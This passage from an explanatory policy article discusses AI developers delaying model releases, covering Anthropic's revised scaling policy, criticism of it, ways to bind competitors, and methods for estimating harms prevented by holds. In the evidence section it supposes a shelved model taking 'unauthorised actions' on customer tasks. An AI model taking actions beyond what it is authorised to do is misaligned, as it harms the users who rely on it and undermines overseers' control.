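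The company also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It thought such uncertain evidence would not persuade other companies or governments to act. Some of the strongest safeguards were also beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that a company facing a costly pause has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold.

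In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace or dramatically speed up whole teams of top researchers. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

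Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider safety commitments from any AI developer worthless. Williams and Freund worry that the new policy makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse. They also argue that an actual pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved others to act. They say Anthropic should, by its own logic, be pushing harder for regulation. Still, they came to view the new policy more favourably because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, promised regular public risk reports and was open about a commitment it probably would not have honoured.

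Anthropic's argument is convincing for a long pause by one company, given how near its closed-model competitors are. It is much weaker for a pause of a few weeks. Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September and still released a new flagship model in November.

### Ways to bind competitors too

Suppose a 30-day hold costs a developer $100 million if its rivals keep selling, but $20 million if they hold back too, because customers then have little to switch to. A developer that values the reduction in risk at $50 million would hold back only if its rivals did. Anything that lets it rely on them to hold back could therefore change its decision.

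The most direct way to keep competitors from undoing a delay is a rule that applies to everyone who sells in a market. Anthropic says the best approach is probably for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers, with countries aligning their standards of evidence. A market rule removes much of the disadvantage among the companies it covers, but developers can launch elsewhere first. Downloaded weights also cross borders easily, so the rule has to cover open-weight models too. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review does not cover them so far.

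Developers could also agree on shared triggers, so that the same finding obliges each of them to take the same action. Anthropic's promise to delay when its competitors have strong safeguards is a step in this direction, but Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they do. Auditors working inside several companies could provide that information. The companies would also need protection from antitrust claims.

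Agreements between governments would have to include China, where Z.ai develops GLM, Moonshot develops Kimi, and DeepSeek develops its own models. Governments could start with the publication of model weights, the release decision that is hardest to reverse, by agreeing to test models for dangerous hacking or weapons skills beforehand and share the results. Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3, which shows that two governments can produce a common assessment, but the test did not oblige either to restrict the model.

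Progress since September has been modest. The American AI Security Act and Australia's planned standards would bind every developer they cover, but neither is law yet. The signatories of the White House accord have not adopted the common testing method that a shared trigger would need.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Developers could estimate how much harm their past holds prevented. OpenAI could replay recent tasks with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and with the model its customers kept using, then multiply the difference in failure rates by the number of tasks during the delay. If the shelved model took three more unauthorised actions per million tasks than the current one, and customers ran two million tasks a day, a 40-day delay would have prevented about 240 such actions. An outside reviewer could then judge how serious they were. This method would miss very rare disasters,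 which may be the main reason for a hold.

The June suspension could provide evidence about the harms of delay, because it cut off all of Fable 5's users at once. Anthropic should be able to tell from its records how many customers left and how many came back after 1 July. Researchers could survey customers about which models they used in between, and security teams could report which vulnerabilities they found late because they had lost access. The competitive argument against short holds would be much weaker if most customers returned within weeks. But if many moved permanently to models with weaker safeguards, the suspension may have increased the overall risk.
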